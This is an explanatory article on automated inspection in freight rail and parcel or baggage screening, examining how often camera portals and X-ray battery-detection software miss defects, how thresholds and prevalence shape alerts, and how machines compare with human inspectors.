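# Automated safety inspection in rail and parcel logistics: missed defects, drift and human oversight

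## What does automated inspection do, and when does safety depend on it?

Automated safety inspection uses software to check the output of cameras, X-ray scanners and other sensors for dangerous faults in vehicles and goods in transit. Freight railways use it on passing trains, and airports and parcel carriers use it on baggage and air cargo, often to find lithium batteries, which can catch fire. The software flags some items for a person to check and clears the rest. A miss is a defective item that the software clears, and the harm it can do depends largely on whether a person would have inspected the item anyway.

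### The hazards

On 10 August 2023, part of a wheel disc broke off the eleventh wagon of a 30-wagon freight train in Switzerland's Gotthard Base Tunnel. According to Swissinfo's *Broken wheel responsible for 2023 Gotthard tunnel derailment*, the front of the train went straight over a set of points and the rear went onto a connecting track, which led to a derailment and a collision. The cause was metal fatigue. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Safety recommendation no. 183* (2023) explains that a crack in a wheel disc grows slowly as the wheel continues to carry loads. The wheel therefore probably ran with a crack for some time, during which an inspection might have found it. According to Swissinfo's *Broken wheel caused Gotthard Base Tunnel derailment, report confirms*, the train control systems then in place could not detect the earlier damage.

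Smaller parts also affect safety. On many freight cars, a bolted plate called the carrier iron holds up the coupler. If the plate fails, the coupler can drop onto the track and derail the cars behind it.

The hazard in air transport is fire from lithium batteries, which can ignite after overcharging, a short circuit, damage or poor manufacture. *Detection of lithium batteries using security screening equipment*, a 2024 study for the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), cites UPS Flight 6, a cargo aircraft that crashed in Dubai on 3 September 2010 after lithium batteries burned on board. The fire damaged the aircraft's fire protection and critical systems, and the crew died. Crews have dealt with burning phones in the cabin, but they cannot reach a bag in the hold. International rules therefore ban spare batteries from checked baggage, but allow batteries of up to 100 watt-hours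 inside devices (about as big as a smartphone but twice as thick), or up to 160 watt-hours with the airline's approval.

Parcel carriers also deal with senders who do not declare what they ship. FreightWaves' *FAA fines firms for unsafe lithium-ion battery shipments on cargo jets* describes a company that gave FedEx undeclared phone batteries four times. On one of those occasions, a small fire broke out and three batteries melted together.

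### A railcar passes through a portal

An inspection portal is a trackside frame of cameras and lights that photographs every railcar as it passes. Norfolk Southern, a freight railway with lines in 22 US states, opened its first portal in Ohio in 2023. It had ten in service by the end of 2025, according to its *Driving safety and innovation*.

As a train approaches, sensors measure its speed, and a computer times each camera to photograph only the parts of interest. Georgia Tech's research institute engineered the hardware, and the university's *Digital Inspection Portal Uses AI and Machine Vision to Examine Moving Trains* (2024) reports that the system has 38 cameras, takes about a thousand photographs of each car and collects up to 500 gigabytes of data per train. Trackside computers analyse the images within minutes.

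Many narrow programs do the analysis. Luczak (2025), in *Next-Level Safety and Efficiency*, puts their number at 75, each checking for specific conditions. According to the Association of American Railroads' *How Do Digital Train Inspection Portals Work?*, when a program finds something, the system sends an alert that identifies the exact car and component. At Norfolk Southern, specialists at a desk in the network operations centre review the alert.

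The railway's chief safety officer told Luczak that 99% of the conditions that trigger alerts are very minor and can wait until the car is next on a repair track. For a condition in the top severity tier, the desk tells the crew to stop the train safely and inspect the car from the ground. The crew sends back photographs through an app. If these confirm the fault, the car may go to a nearby siding at walking pace, or travel on at reduced speed to a place where mechanics can deal with it. In 2024 Norfolk Southern handled more than 25,000 defects its portals found, of which 85, or roughly one in 300, were in the top tier.

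Detecting a defect and judging its severity are separate tasks. CN, a Canadian railway with seven portals, calls for preventive repair when one of the six bolts in the carrier iron is loose or missing. If three are missing, it classes the defect as critical, meaning that the car is highly likely to interrupt service unless it is repaired.

Not every portal uses software to find defects. Canadian Pacific Kansas City (CPKC) runs one near Maple Creek, Saskatchewan, that takes 72 images of each car and sends them to remote offices, where trained employees look for defects. The National Research Council of Canada's *Enhancing railcar safety with machine vision technology* mentions AI only as a possible later improvement. The number of images partly explains why some portals use such software and others don't. At 72 images a car, a 120-car train produces 8,640, which a team might be able to work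 through, but at a thousand a car the total is 120,000. A researcher interviewed in Marsh (2025), *Freight Rail AI Evolution*, said that inspecting both sides of such a train by ordinary means can take an hour, and he thought the volume of data leaves railways little choice but to let a machine pinpoint the problems.

### A bag passes through an X-ray line

Airports already X-ray checked baggage for explosives, and battery detection is an extra program on the same machines. EASA's study sets out the usual four levels of screening. At level 1, the scanner makes the image and the software analyses it. If the software raises no alert, the bag goes on towards the aircraft, and normally nobody looks at its image. If there is an alert, a screener at level 2 studies the image and accepts or rejects the bag. A rejected bag goes to another screener at level 3, who can examine the image in more detail.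 Level 4 is a physical search, typically with the passenger present.

One bag in EASA's airport trial went through every stage of inspection. The software flagged a power bank and some loose AA cells, and the screeners at levels 2 and 3 both rejected the bag. Staff then opened it with the passenger present. They found the power bank, which was not allowed in the hold, and at least some of the loose cells were zinc rather than lithium. They also found two lithium batteries inside an electronic device, which the rules permit. The passenger moved the prohibited items to a cabin bag.

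Parcels go through a similar sequence, though the sender is usually far away when someone opens the box. Smiths Detection's *iCMORE lithium batteries and dangerous goods*, a manufacturer's brochure, advertises battery detection as an addition to X-ray machines that air-cargo handlers already use. The addition is necessary because software finds only what its makers built it to find. A paper from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, put the existing automated X-ray equipment's detection rate for lithium batteries at zero. Similarly, if none of the portal's programs covers a railcar defect, there will be no alert even when the photograph shows the defect plainly.

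Railcars have an advantage over bags because they are inspected repeatedly, while a bag normally gets one scan before its flight. More than 75% of Norfolk Southern's traffic passes a portal each month, so a slowly growing crack missed on one pass may set off an alert on a later one, unless something such as dirt or an unusual wheel design hides it every time.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

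An automated inspection system usually bases an alert on a number, such as a score for how closely a part in an image resembles a known defect, or the temperature of a wheel measured by a trackside detector. The *threshold* is the value beyond which the system raises an alert.

At any threshold, the system can make two kinds of error. A *miss*, or false negative, is a defective item that it clears. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a sound item that it flags. The *detection rate* is the share of defective items that it flags, and the *miss rate* is the share that it clears. *Prevalence* is the share of all inspected items that are defective. One airport operator in EASA's study opened 1,000 checked bags and found unauthorised lithium batteries in 1.1% of them. Critical defects on railcars are presumably much rarer.

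Prevalence has a large effect on what an alert means, and the effect is easy to underestimate. Take 100,000 items of which 100 are defective, a prevalence of 0.1%. The system finds 95% of the defective items and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. (These are invented figures, chosen for easy arithmetic.)

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
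| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,093 alerts, 95 are real, or about 1 in 22, even though the software flags only one sound item in fifty. A reviewer would correctly dismiss 21 alerts for every real one. At the 1.1% prevalence in that airport's bags, the same software would give 1,045 true alerts and 1,978 false ones, so about one in three would be real. It would also miss 55 items instead of 5.

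About 1 in 19,600 cleared items is defective, compared with 1 in 1,000 items before inspection. But the system's records don't distinguish the five defective items that were cleared from the other 97,902, since none of them has an alert. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a system either. This one classifies about 98.0% of items correctly, while a system that never raised an alert would classify about 99.9% correctly and miss every defect.

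An operator who wants fewer misses can lower the threshold so that weaker signs of a defect trigger an alert. Some sound items also show weak signs, so they trigger alerts too. The number of these false alerts depends on how much the scores of sound and defective items overlap, which varies by system. The next table shows how this trade-off might look for the same 100,000 items. The middle row is the system above, and the other two rows are also invented settings.

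| Threshold | Detection rate | Sound items flagged | Misses | False alarms | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 20 | about 200 | 1 in 3.5 |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 5 | 1,998 | 1 in 22 |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 1 | 9,990 | 1 in 102 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 15 more defects, with about 120 extra false alarms for each. Lowering it from middle to low finds 4 more, with about 2,000 extra false alarms for each. Someone has to review every alert, and screeners in EASA's trial took roughly 22 seconds on each battery alert. At that pace, review would take about 13 hours at the middle threshold and about 62 at the low one. The choice of threshold depends on how serious a miss is compared with an hour of a reviewer's time or a stopped train. A railway could reasonably accept many more false alarms for a cracked wheel than for a worn brake shoe.

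Because of the same trade-off, a claim about one kind of error is hard to judge on its own. Norfolk Southern describes its algorithms as very accurate, with very few false indications, but a low false-alarm rate is easy to get by setting a high threshold. A count of defects found, however large, doesn't give a detection rate either, because it leaves out the defects that were missed.

### Added check, triage or replacement

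The consequences of a missed defect depend on the procedure around the software, and the same software can be used in three ways. As an *added check*, it runs alongside an unchanged human inspection. In *triage*, it selects which items people look at. As a *replacement*, it is used instead of a human inspection.

In the earlier example of 100 defective items, inspectors working without software might find 80. With the software as an added check, they would still examine the 5 items it missed and, at the same rate, would find 4, so one defective item gets through. In triage, nobody looks at the items the software clears, so all 5 get through, along with any defective item whose alert a reviewer wrongly dismisses. With replacement, all 5 also get through.

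Leaving five defective items is still much better than leaving 20, and the serious argument for replacement is that a machine with known misses may miss fewer defects than the people it replaces. But that argument depends on the 95% detection rate. If the real rate is 70%, the added check leaves 6 defective items, which is still an improvement on 20, while triage and replacement leave at least 30, which is worse than having no software. A poor added check mostly wastes money, provided that the inspectors keep working as carefully as before. With triage or replacement, overestimating the detection rate can lead an operator to adopt software that makes inspection less safe.

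The added check probably rescues fewer than 4 items out of 5, since that figure assumes that people find the software's misses as reliably as they find anything else. The National Research Council of Canada found that the greatest advantage of portal images is their view of the undercarriage, which inspectors often have trouble seeing. If the portal misses a crack there, an inspector beside the train may well miss it too.

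Railways generally describe their portals as added checks. CN's *Automated Inspection Portal* says that the system complements current manual inspections, and Norfolk Southern's safety chief told Luczak that the car inspector makes the regular visual inspection and also looks closely at whatever the portal has flagged. But in the same article, a CN vice president says one benefit is that he no longer has two or three people possibly walking an entire train, because the portal shows them where the defect is. Using the portal this way is closer to triage. If inspectors check only the cars it flags, the cleared cars no longer get a second inspection. This change can happen gradually, without a software update or an announcement.

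Replacement is usually more visible, because a regulator has to agree to it. In the United States, railways may add as much automated inspection as they like, but they need a waiver from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) before they cut back the required visual inspections (Stephens, 2025, *CPKC says FRA is open to automated and streamlined track and train*). Lassen (2025) reports one such waiver, for track, in *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*. In Canada, CN has an exemption for some trains that pass through Winnipeg. By the vice president's account, CN's mechanics inspect these trains remotely from the portal's images instead of walking along them, and do not rely on the portal's algorithms. But in testimony on openparliament.ca, a CN witness gave the credit to algorithms and artificial intelligence when describing a portal test, which the witness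 placed in the Winnipeg area. Either the arrangement differed between tests or the two accounts disagree.

CPKC's wheel-temperature detectors are a clearer example of automation replacing an inspection, and they use no image recognition. They sit beside the track on long descents in western Canada and measure the temperature of the wheels on passing trains. Working brakes heat the wheels, so a cold wheel suggests a brake that is not applying properly. If a train passes without an alert, it may skip a brake test at a later terminal. CPKC's chief operating officer says the method identified 30% more defects than the standard tests, and if that is right, replacing the test may well be worthwhile. However, a train with a bad brake that the detector misses can also skip the test that might have found it.

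## How often do railcar scanners miss defects, and why?

Replacing a human inspection with a machine is safe only if the machine finds enough of the defects. The US rail industry and the FRA ran several trials of camera systems between 2008 and 2018 and reported detection rates from 50% to over 99%. Much of that spread comes from which defects the testers used and how few there were. The systems in service in 2025 and 2026 are newer and probably much better, but Norfolk Southern has mostly published counts of defects found rather than detection rates.

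### Trials on a test track

Much of the early testing took place near Pueblo, Colorado, where Transportation Technology Center, Inc. (TTCI), a subsidiary of the Association of American Railroads, had a loop of test track. A heavy train ran around the loop every night. Staff could also run a "hospital train" of cars with known defects, which let testers count missed defects as well as detections.

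*Automated Safety Appliance Inspection System Evaluation* (Robeda and Kalay, 2009) describes a blind test of two makers' systems on ladders, handholds and similar parts that workers use when they climb on a car. Staff bent, removed or blocked these parts on a few cars of a 50-car coal train, then ran the train past the cameras at 15, 25 and 35 miles an hour. One system was tested on only five defects, which each passed the cameras 30 times, and it detected them 149 times out of 150. The other was tested on six defects, which each passed 28 times, and it detected them 166 times out of 168.

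Both systems also raised many false alarms, mostly because the software failed to find a part that was in place and reported it missing. This probably helped the detection rates, since a system that reports a part missing whenever it can't find it will do well on a test where some parts really are missing.

A later trial dealt with the truck, the frame that carries the wheels and springs under each end of a railcar. Witte and Chaparro (2015), in *Fully Automated Train Scan*, tested whether a system from KLD Labs could detect missing bolts on the cap over the end of each axle. The system detected the one missing bolt on the hospital train 17 times and missed it 12 times. In 11 of the 12 misses, a ladder on the car or the ladder's shadow covered the spot. Nothing covered it in the other miss, and KLD was still looking for the cause.

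The same software then checked the nightly train. In 67 passes it made 58,230 checks and reported 88 missing bolts, but staff found every bolt in place. The false-alarm rate was only 0.15%, yet a four-axle car has eight of these caps, so the software averaged about 1.3 false alarms per pass for this one type of bolt.

The hospital train also carried one broken spring and, elsewhere, a gap where a spring should have been. Here are the results beside the others:

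| Defect on the test train | Different defects | Passes of each | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladders, handholds and similar parts, first system | 5 | 30 | 149 | 1 |
| Ladders, handholds and similar parts, second system | 6 | 28 | 166 | 2 |
| Missing axle-cap bolt | 1 | 29 | 17 | 12 |
| Broken spring | 1 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Missing spring | 1 | 29 | 24 | 5 |

I think the table shows why nobody should read the bolt result as a 59% detection rate for missing bolts in general. The system scanned the same gap on the same car in all 29 passes, with the same ladder in the way. It might have scored 29 out of 29 if staff had removed a bolt from an axle with no ladder near it, or zero if they had chosen a bolt that a ladder always covers.

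Repeated passes show how much speed, direction and sunlight change the result for a given defect. To learn how well a system finds other defects, a tester needs to try it on many different ones, and five or six are very few. A system that finds only 55% of all defects would still find all five in a random sample about one time in twenty. The five in the 2008 test were not a random sample, because staff made them for the test.

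### Trials in ordinary traffic

At Gallup, New Mexico, BNSF Railway tested a Beena Vision system that photographs the undersides of cars with nine cameras between the rails. *Undercarriage and Structural Component Monitoring in Revenue Service* (TTCI, 2015) reports that over nine months in 2014 the software found 15 missing fasteners in the carrier irons that hold up the couplers. About 2,300 trains pass the site each month, so the software found roughly one missing fastener for every 1,400 trains.

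TTCI concluded that the system inspected these fasteners reliably. The evidence is mostly that it raised few false alerts. There is no account of anyone checking the cars it cleared, so the 15 it found could be nearly all of the missing fasteners or a small part of them. Another program checked the centre sill, the main beam along the bottom of a car, for breaks with a gap of two inches or more. In ten months it found none, but there may have been none to find.

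The FRA then paid for a longer test of the KLD truck scanner, on a CSX line south of Waycross, Georgia, from December 2016 to December 2018. The test produced two reports. *Revenue Service Evaluation of a Truck Component Inspection System* (Witte, Meddah and colleagues, 2021) has the later date but covers the earlier stage, the installation. The scanner sent so many false reports with pictures attached that they overloaded the data link, and KLD stopped all reports for a while.

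*In-Service Performance of a Truck Component Inspection System* (Stewart, Witte and Meddah, 2020) reports that by June 2018 the latest version of the software had checked 12,014 spring nests of six types for broken springs. It found one of the two broken springs that reviewers knew of and missed the other. It also flagged 658 sound nests as broken, a false-alarm rate between 1.5% and 8.7% depending on the type. With four nests to a car, a 100-car train would set off about 22 false alarms.

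The software detected one of two broken springs, which is too small a sample for a reliable detection rate. The table lists false negatives as 0.05%, which is the one miss divided by all 2,038 nests of that type, almost all of them sound. The software missed 50% of the broken springs, so anyone who read the 0.05% as a miss rate would wrongly think it caught nearly all of them.

Two other results have a similar weakness. Stewart and colleagues call the check for missing springs extremely reliable, but the traffic contained no known missing springs, so this part of the test showed only that the software raised no false alarms. They also report a 100% true-positive rate for missing bolts across 1,176 axles but don't say how many bolts were missing. They acknowledge that nobody knew the true condition of every car and that reviewers looked at only some of the images. More broken springs may have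 gone unnoticed.

The scanner also ran for only 80% of the hours from March to July 2018, against a target of 99%, mainly because the air conditioning in the equipment hut broke down. Miss rates leave out any defects on trains that passed while it was off, because the software never examined those trains.

### Why a scanner misses a defect

The simplest reason scanners miss defects is that something blocks their view of the part. On the test track it was a ladder, and on the CSX line it was ladders, steps, side beams and handbrake chains. Accuracy also depends on how the software treats a part it can't see. KLD's software at first reported covered bolts as missing, which caused false alarms. KLD then changed the software so that it raised no alert for covered bolts, which Stewart and colleagues count as an improvement in accuracy.

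The change certainly reduced the false alarms. But when a step completely covers the place where a bolt should be, the picture doesn't show whether the bolt is there. Software that raises no alarm for a covered bolt would presumably also raise none for a covered empty hole. The change may therefore have turned some false alarms into possible misses, which are much harder to notice. A safer design would report that the part was not visible.

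More cameras help when one part of a railcar blocks the view of another. Norfolk Southern's portals photograph the front, back, top, bottom and sides of each car, according to Georgia Tech, so a bolt that a ladder hides from one camera may be visible to another. Some parts will still be hidden from every camera.

Poor lighting can prevent the software from detecting a part that is in full view. On the CSX line, the software reported one visible bolt as missing because the image had too little contrast. Other images were so bright that they lost detail. The system at Gallup needed new lighting because its images were worse than those from the test track.

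Image quality also interacts with the threshold. KLD's software scores the quality of its images, and Witte and Chaparro explain that accepting poorer images lets it find more defects but may cause more false alarms. An operator who sets a strict quality limit to reduce false alarms therefore leaves more parts unexamined. Dirt presumably has the same effect as poor light, since a crack under grime may not show in the image.

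Even with a good picture, the software must find the right part before it can judge whether the part is sound. This is difficult because railcars differ so much. KLD sorted the springs on the CSX line into seven arrangements, while the test train had only one. At Gallup, there were too many different brake layouts for the brake-part program to handle. The program also could not identify brake parts that hung too low, because it worked from flat images, which have no depth.

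These older programs relied on simple rules that could fail. KLD's software reported a missing bolt when it found a round hole where the bolt head should be, and an unusual type of bolt on one car caused a false alarm. I expect it could also miss a bolt that had snapped, because the stump left in the hole might not look like a hole. The software identified broken springs by their uneven coils, but some heavily compressed springs also have uneven coils, and these caused all 21 false alarms in the hospital-train test.

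At Gallup, the system flagged a serious defect by luck. The body of a car had come off the bowl-shaped seat on which it rests, a condition the system was not programmed to detect. But the carrier iron was no longer in its expected position, so the software reported it missing. TTCI logged this alert as the only false detection of the test. If the car body had shifted a little less, it might have passed without an alert.

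Newer software mostly learns from example pictures instead of following rules written by programmers. It handles variety much better, but the defects that matter most are rare, so there are few examples to learn from. Some 20,000 trains at Gallup yielded 15 missing fasteners and no broken sills, and the 12,014 spring nests on the CSX line yielded two broken springs. Staff can create defects deliberately, as they did for the hospital train, but a bolt removed with a wrench may not look like one that has worked loose over years.

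Somebody also has to label the examples correctly. Stewart and colleagues say that the companies that write the software are not experts in inspecting trains, and that development had been inefficient trial and error. TTCI responded with a program in which experienced railway staff could review the images and record what they saw. The program also guards against a bias in the examples. If a company collects images only from alerts, it gets more of the defects its software already finds and none of those the software misses.

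People looking through the CSX images in this way found a broken spring and a spring that had come out of its nest, which the software had not flagged. On the test track they found a wheel with a shattered rim, and staff confirmed the damage at the train. No program for detecting shattered rims existed at the time.

It is hard to tell from outside how much of this gap remains. Progressive Railroading's *Why is NS high on AI?* reported that Norfolk Southern had more than 40 programs when it had seven portals, and by July 2025 Luczak put the number at 75. If most of the new programs cover new conditions, the portals had been photographing those conditions for some time without raising alerts. The growth is a reason to expect fewer misses now, but it also suggests that some conditions still have no program.

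Finally, some faults don't show on the outside. ABC News' *Norfolk Southern rule that railcars be inspected in less than a minute* quotes Karl Alexy, then the FRA's chief safety officer, as saying that inspectors would find it difficult to spot a failing bearing sealed inside an axle, or a cracked wheel, even with much more time. A good camera may be better than a person at finding cracks on the surface of a wheel, but it can't photograph a crack inside the metal or the inside of a bearing. This limit affects some of the most dangerous faults, since in 2017 wheels were the largest mechanical cause of US derailments and axles and bearings the second largest, ahead of truck components. To detect these hidden faults, railways use instruments that measure heat, sound or the force of a wheel on the rail.

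### Named defects or anything unusual

All of these programs check for particular faults. The alternative is software that flags anything out of the ordinary. *Undercarriage and Truck Component Inspection of Railcars Using New Vision TFDS* (Witte and Lindeman, 2017) describes one such system, which TTCI tested, from the Chinese company New Vision. Cameras and lasers make a three-dimensional image of a car's underside and trucks. The software compares it with an earlier image of the same car and flags the differences, and a person decides whether each one is a defect.

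This approach is attractive because nobody has to anticipate the defect. A part that has broken off changes the image whether or not there is a program for that part. Staff stuck small magnets on a car to imitate damage, and the software consistently found those above its size limit, a cube three-quarters of an inch on each side.

The software also flagged slight variations in exposure. Dirt, rust, a moved lever, a recent repair or a tumbleweed would count as differences too, and the software could not tell them from damage. Someone would have to check every flag, which on a busy line could use up most of the labour the machine was meant to save.

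A worse problem for safety is that the software can't check the first image of a car, because it has no earlier image to compare it with. If a car arrives from another railway with a part already missing, that first image becomes the reference, and later comparisons treat the missing part as normal. Only a person looking at the first image would catch the defect.

The system may also miss damage that grows slowly. It compares each image with the one from the previous pass, so a crack that grows slightly between passes might never show enough change to set off an alert. Witte and Lindeman don't discuss this case, and a manufacturer could address it by keeping an older image for comparison. But this version of the system was probably never suited to finding cracks, which are usually much smaller than three-quarters of an inch in at least one direction.

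The two approaches fail on different defects, so there is a case for using both. Programs for named defects could handle the common and the critical faults with few false alarms, while a comparison with earlier images could send a reviewer a limited number of large, unexplained changes. The operator would still face the threshold problem of deciding how large a change must be to need review.

### How well people do

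Human inspectors also miss defects, so a machine that misses a third of them may be less bad than it sounds. The evidence on railcar inspectors is thin but not flattering. ABC News reported in late 2024 that when FRA inspectors checked cars the railways had already inspected, 13% to 15% still had defects. Most of the defects were minor, such as bent handrails, and would not cause a derailment.

This figure counts cars rather than defects and leaves out the defects that the railways' inspectors found, so it is not a miss rate. For example, with 14% of cars still defective after inspection, the inspection left defects on 70% of the defective cars if 20% of all cars had defects beforehand, but on 28% if half did. The FRA's inspectors probably missed some defects as well.

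Lack of time is one likely cause of missed defects. The major freight railways' inspectors spent an average of 1 minute 38 seconds on each car while a federal inspector was watching, but documents showed about 44 seconds when no federal inspector was there. Their union says there are more than 90 points to check on each side of a car, which leaves about a quarter of a second per point in a 44-second inspection.

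The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017) properly measures how well track inspection finds defects. It compares human inspectors with a track geometry measurement system (TGMS), which uses sensors on a rail vehicle to measure the position and shape of the rails and report where either exceeds a limit. The researchers used 11 miles of track in Virginia and 13 in Texas. At each site, four federal inspectors took turns riding in a road vehicle fitted with rail wheels and pressed a button whenever they saw deteriorated track. The TGMS made four runs at each site, and human editors removed what they took to be false alarms. A consultant with long experience in track inspection examined the line before and after, mostly on foot where the others had reported something, and the researchers treated his findings as the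 truth.

The inspectors missed 57% of the deteriorated places on average, with a false-alarm rate of 8%. The TGMS with its editors missed 66%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. These figures are averages over several overlapping categories, some of which include ordinary wear. Based on the study's counts, the inspectors missed a little over 55% of the places that the consultant considered critical to safety, and the edited TGMS missed about 64%. The best inspector missed 31% of these safety-critical places and the worst missed 80%.

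Some features of the test made the inspectors look worse than they are. They had to stay in the vehicle, whereas they would normally get out to examine anything suspicious, though getting out would mainly have reduced their false alarms. They also judged the track by the standard for a faster class of line, which increased the number of defects to find. The TGMS does not measure rotten ties or loose spikes, and it missed a place where water had washed out the stones under the track, because the rails had not yet moved. But it did better than the inspectors on safety-critical faults that involved the position of the rails.

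The study uses signal detection theory, which separates two explanations for a miss. One is low *sensitivity*: the observer can't tell a bad place from a good one. The other is *bias*: the observer can tell them apart fairly well but says "defect" only when very sure. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Moving the threshold changes both rates together and leaves d′ the same. (The data did not follow the normal curve, so the researchers used a related measure that does not depend on it.)

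Three of the inspectors in Texas illustrate the difference. One found 83 of 131 defective stretches of track, with 8 false alarms. Another found 44 of 129, with 19 false alarms. A different threshold for reporting defects can't explain why the first did better on both measures. A third found 26 of 131, but with 3 false alarms, so caution about reporting defects may account for much of the shortfall.

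Overall, the researchers found no difference in sensitivity between the inspectors and the edited TGMS, and both were strongly biased towards reporting no defect. They object to calling this human error. An organisation that penalises false alarms, even informally, will get more misses, and they suspect that training had taught the editors to avoid false alarms above all. They add that a high miss rate can be acceptable if inspections are frequent and the damage grows slowly.

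On this evidence, automation wouldn't have to be very accurate to outperform human inspectors, at least on track. We can't tell whether a portal outperforms a railcar inspector, because none of the railcar trials tested inspectors and the scanner on the same defects. Such a trial would not be difficult to run with a long train and a few dozen hidden defects.

### Claims about the current systems

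Norfolk Southern's portals are much more capable than the scanners in the trials. In *Turning Finders into Fixers*, the company's chief executive, George (2026), calls AI the railway's most important technology initiative. The company's *Algorithms in Action* has pictures of real, serious defects, including a broken yoke (part of the coupling between cars) and an axle end with two missing cap screws. The 2015 system had a lot of trouble with faults like the missing screws.

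Norfolk Southern's *Introducing the Wheel Integrity System* describes a separate wheel scanner near Chicago, whose six cameras take about 55 pictures of each wheel as trains pass at up to 70 miles an hour. It found a cracked wheel, and the railway took the car out of service after staff confirmed the crack. The fault was similar to the kind that caused the Gotthard derailment. According to the same announcement, the ordinary portals had identified over 50 faulty wheels since January 2025, and the railway had removed them.

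These finds are valuable because they show that the cameras can detect dangerous defects that might otherwise have stayed in traffic, but they don't show how often the cameras miss one. The cameras could have caught 50 of 55 faulty wheels or 50 of 500. The announcement gives neither the number of wheels scanned nor the number of faulty wheels that the portals had cleared.

Automation World's *AI Vision Inspection for Zero Defect Manufacturing* repeats the railway's count of over 25,000 defects, but lists 87 as urgent instead of 85. This count also doesn't show how many defects were missed, and adding the number of railcars inspected would not fix that. Suppose a portal inspects 100,000 railcars and staff confirm its alerts on 5,000 of them, or one in 20. If 5,500 railcars were defective, the portal found 91% of them, but if 20,000 were, it found 25%. Checking the alerts shows how many were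 false alarms. To measure misses, staff would also have to check railcars that had no alert.

Norfolk Southern's statement that more than 75% of its traffic passes a portal each month describes coverage. A claim that the technology finds 75% of defects would be much stronger, and even then the figure would depend on what counts as all the defects. Suppose there are 100 defects, of which the portal finds 60, inspectors find another 20 and nobody finds the remaining 20. The portal found 75% of the *known* defects, but its detection rate is 60%. If inspectors had found only 5 of the defects the portal missed, its share of the known defects would rise to 92%, with no change in its detection rate.

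Research papers give performance figures more often than railways do, but for a different task. Most of the image work listed in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, concerns track, not railcars. The survey lists a combination of three networks with 99% accuracy on pictures of railway defects, and a program with 98% precision at finding missing rail fasteners in drone pictures. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, so a program with 98% precision could still overlook half of the missing fasteners. Accuracy on a collection of pictures depends on how many defects the collector included, and it can't be applied to a line where one part in several thousand is broken, some of the lenses are dirty and a ladder blocks the view.

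One result from the wheel scanner near Chicago could help fill the gap. Norfolk Southern traced a fault the scanner had found to a flaw in an outside supplier's casting. That led to an industry recall, and seven defects were confirmed across North America. If any of those seven wheels had earlier rolled past a portal without an alert, the old images would show whether the flaw was visible. Norfolk Southern didn't mention in its announcement whether anyone had checked them.

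## How often do parcel and baggage scanners miss dangerous goods, and why?

Software that searches X-ray images for lithium batteries can miss a large share of them. In a 2014 study on air cargo, a prototype detected 74% of one kind of bulk pack but only 43% of boxes of phone batteries. In 2024 a newer program flagged batteries in about a fifth of the bags it scanned at a European airport. Nobody measured how many batteries it missed, so the trial doesn't show how much the technology has improved.

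### What automation did to battery checks

Airports automated their X-ray screening to find bombs, but this seems to have unintentionally made undeclared dangerous goods, including lithium batteries, easier to miss. McLachlan (2014) raised the problem with ICAO's dangerous goods panel on behalf of the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) in *The Detection of Lithium Cells and Batteries Through X-ray Screening*, which also said that automation had improved security with less human involvement.

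McLachlan doesn't say why, but the way airports use explosives software suggests a reason. A person who looks at every image for a bomb may also notice a battery, but the software isn't designed to flag one. According to EASA's interviews with airports and airlines, the software typically raises an alarm on 15% to 25% of hold bags, and the rest go straight to the aircraft without anyone checking the image. Most of the airports said their screeners also look for dangerous goods in the alarmed images if they have time after dealing with the explosives alarm. A screener is therefore likely to notice a battery only when something in the same bag has set off the software.

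This arrangement still catches some dangerous goods. One airline told EASA that it had removed more than 7,500 prohibited batteries from hold bags in about six months. Like Norfolk Southern's count of defects, that figure doesn't show how many were missed.

Security rules don't list lithium batteries as prohibited items, so in April 2024 European airports had no duty to search for them. Airlines are responsible for keeping them out of the hold, but usually don't run the scanners. None of the airports EASA interviewed used software to check every hold bag for batteries, nor did any customer of Rapiscan, the scanner manufacturer that led the research.

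Cabin bag screening may also be moving towards showing operators only the bags that software has flagged. *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, from a&s Adria, describes a checkpoint system that works this way. If the software doesn't cover a particular hazard, operators can't spot it in the bags that weren't flagged.

### How software recognises a battery

An X-ray machine sends a beam through a bag or pallet and measures how much comes out. Thick or dense objects absorb more of it. Many machines measure the beam at two energies, because heavy elements absorb low-energy X-rays especially strongly. Software can compare the two measurements to estimate a material's *effective atomic number*, which is roughly an average of the atomic numbers of its elements. Carbon has atomic number 6, and iron has 26.

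EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety* gives lithium-ion batteries an effective atomic number of about 12 to 22 and a density of about 2.0 to 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Lithium is a light element (atomic number 3), so these high values come mostly from the cobalt, iron or manganese in the battery and from its metal parts. The software therefore looks for an object with about the right density and mixture of elements, and sometimes the right shape, rather than for lithium itself. Common explosives consist mostly of lighter elements such as carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, so the software needs different settings to detect them.

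Other objects can resemble a lithium battery on these measures. In the 2014 study, the software identified packs of ordinary alkaline batteries as lithium batteries in 90% of the images, though there were only 20. It also couldn't distinguish lithium-ion batteries, which are rechargeable, from lithium-metal ones, which generally aren't. The distinction mattered because regulators had just agreed to ban shipments of lithium-metal batteries from passenger aircraft.

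Overlapping objects are a harder problem. Where the beam crosses several objects, a simple model of what reaches the detector is

ln(I₀/I) = μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + μ₃x₃ + …

Here I₀ is the strength of the beam going in and I is its strength coming out. For each object, μ is how strongly its material absorbs X-rays and x is its thickness along the beam. The detector measures only the total absorption, and many combinations of materials and thicknesses give the same total. To separate the objects, the software has to use other clues, such as their edges and the areas around them.

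The 2014 software divided the image into regions, discarded those that didn't look like possible batteries, and classified the rest. In a cluttered image, a battery's outline could merge with the objects around it, leaving no clean region to classify. The railcar scanners had a similar problem when they couldn't find the part they were meant to check.

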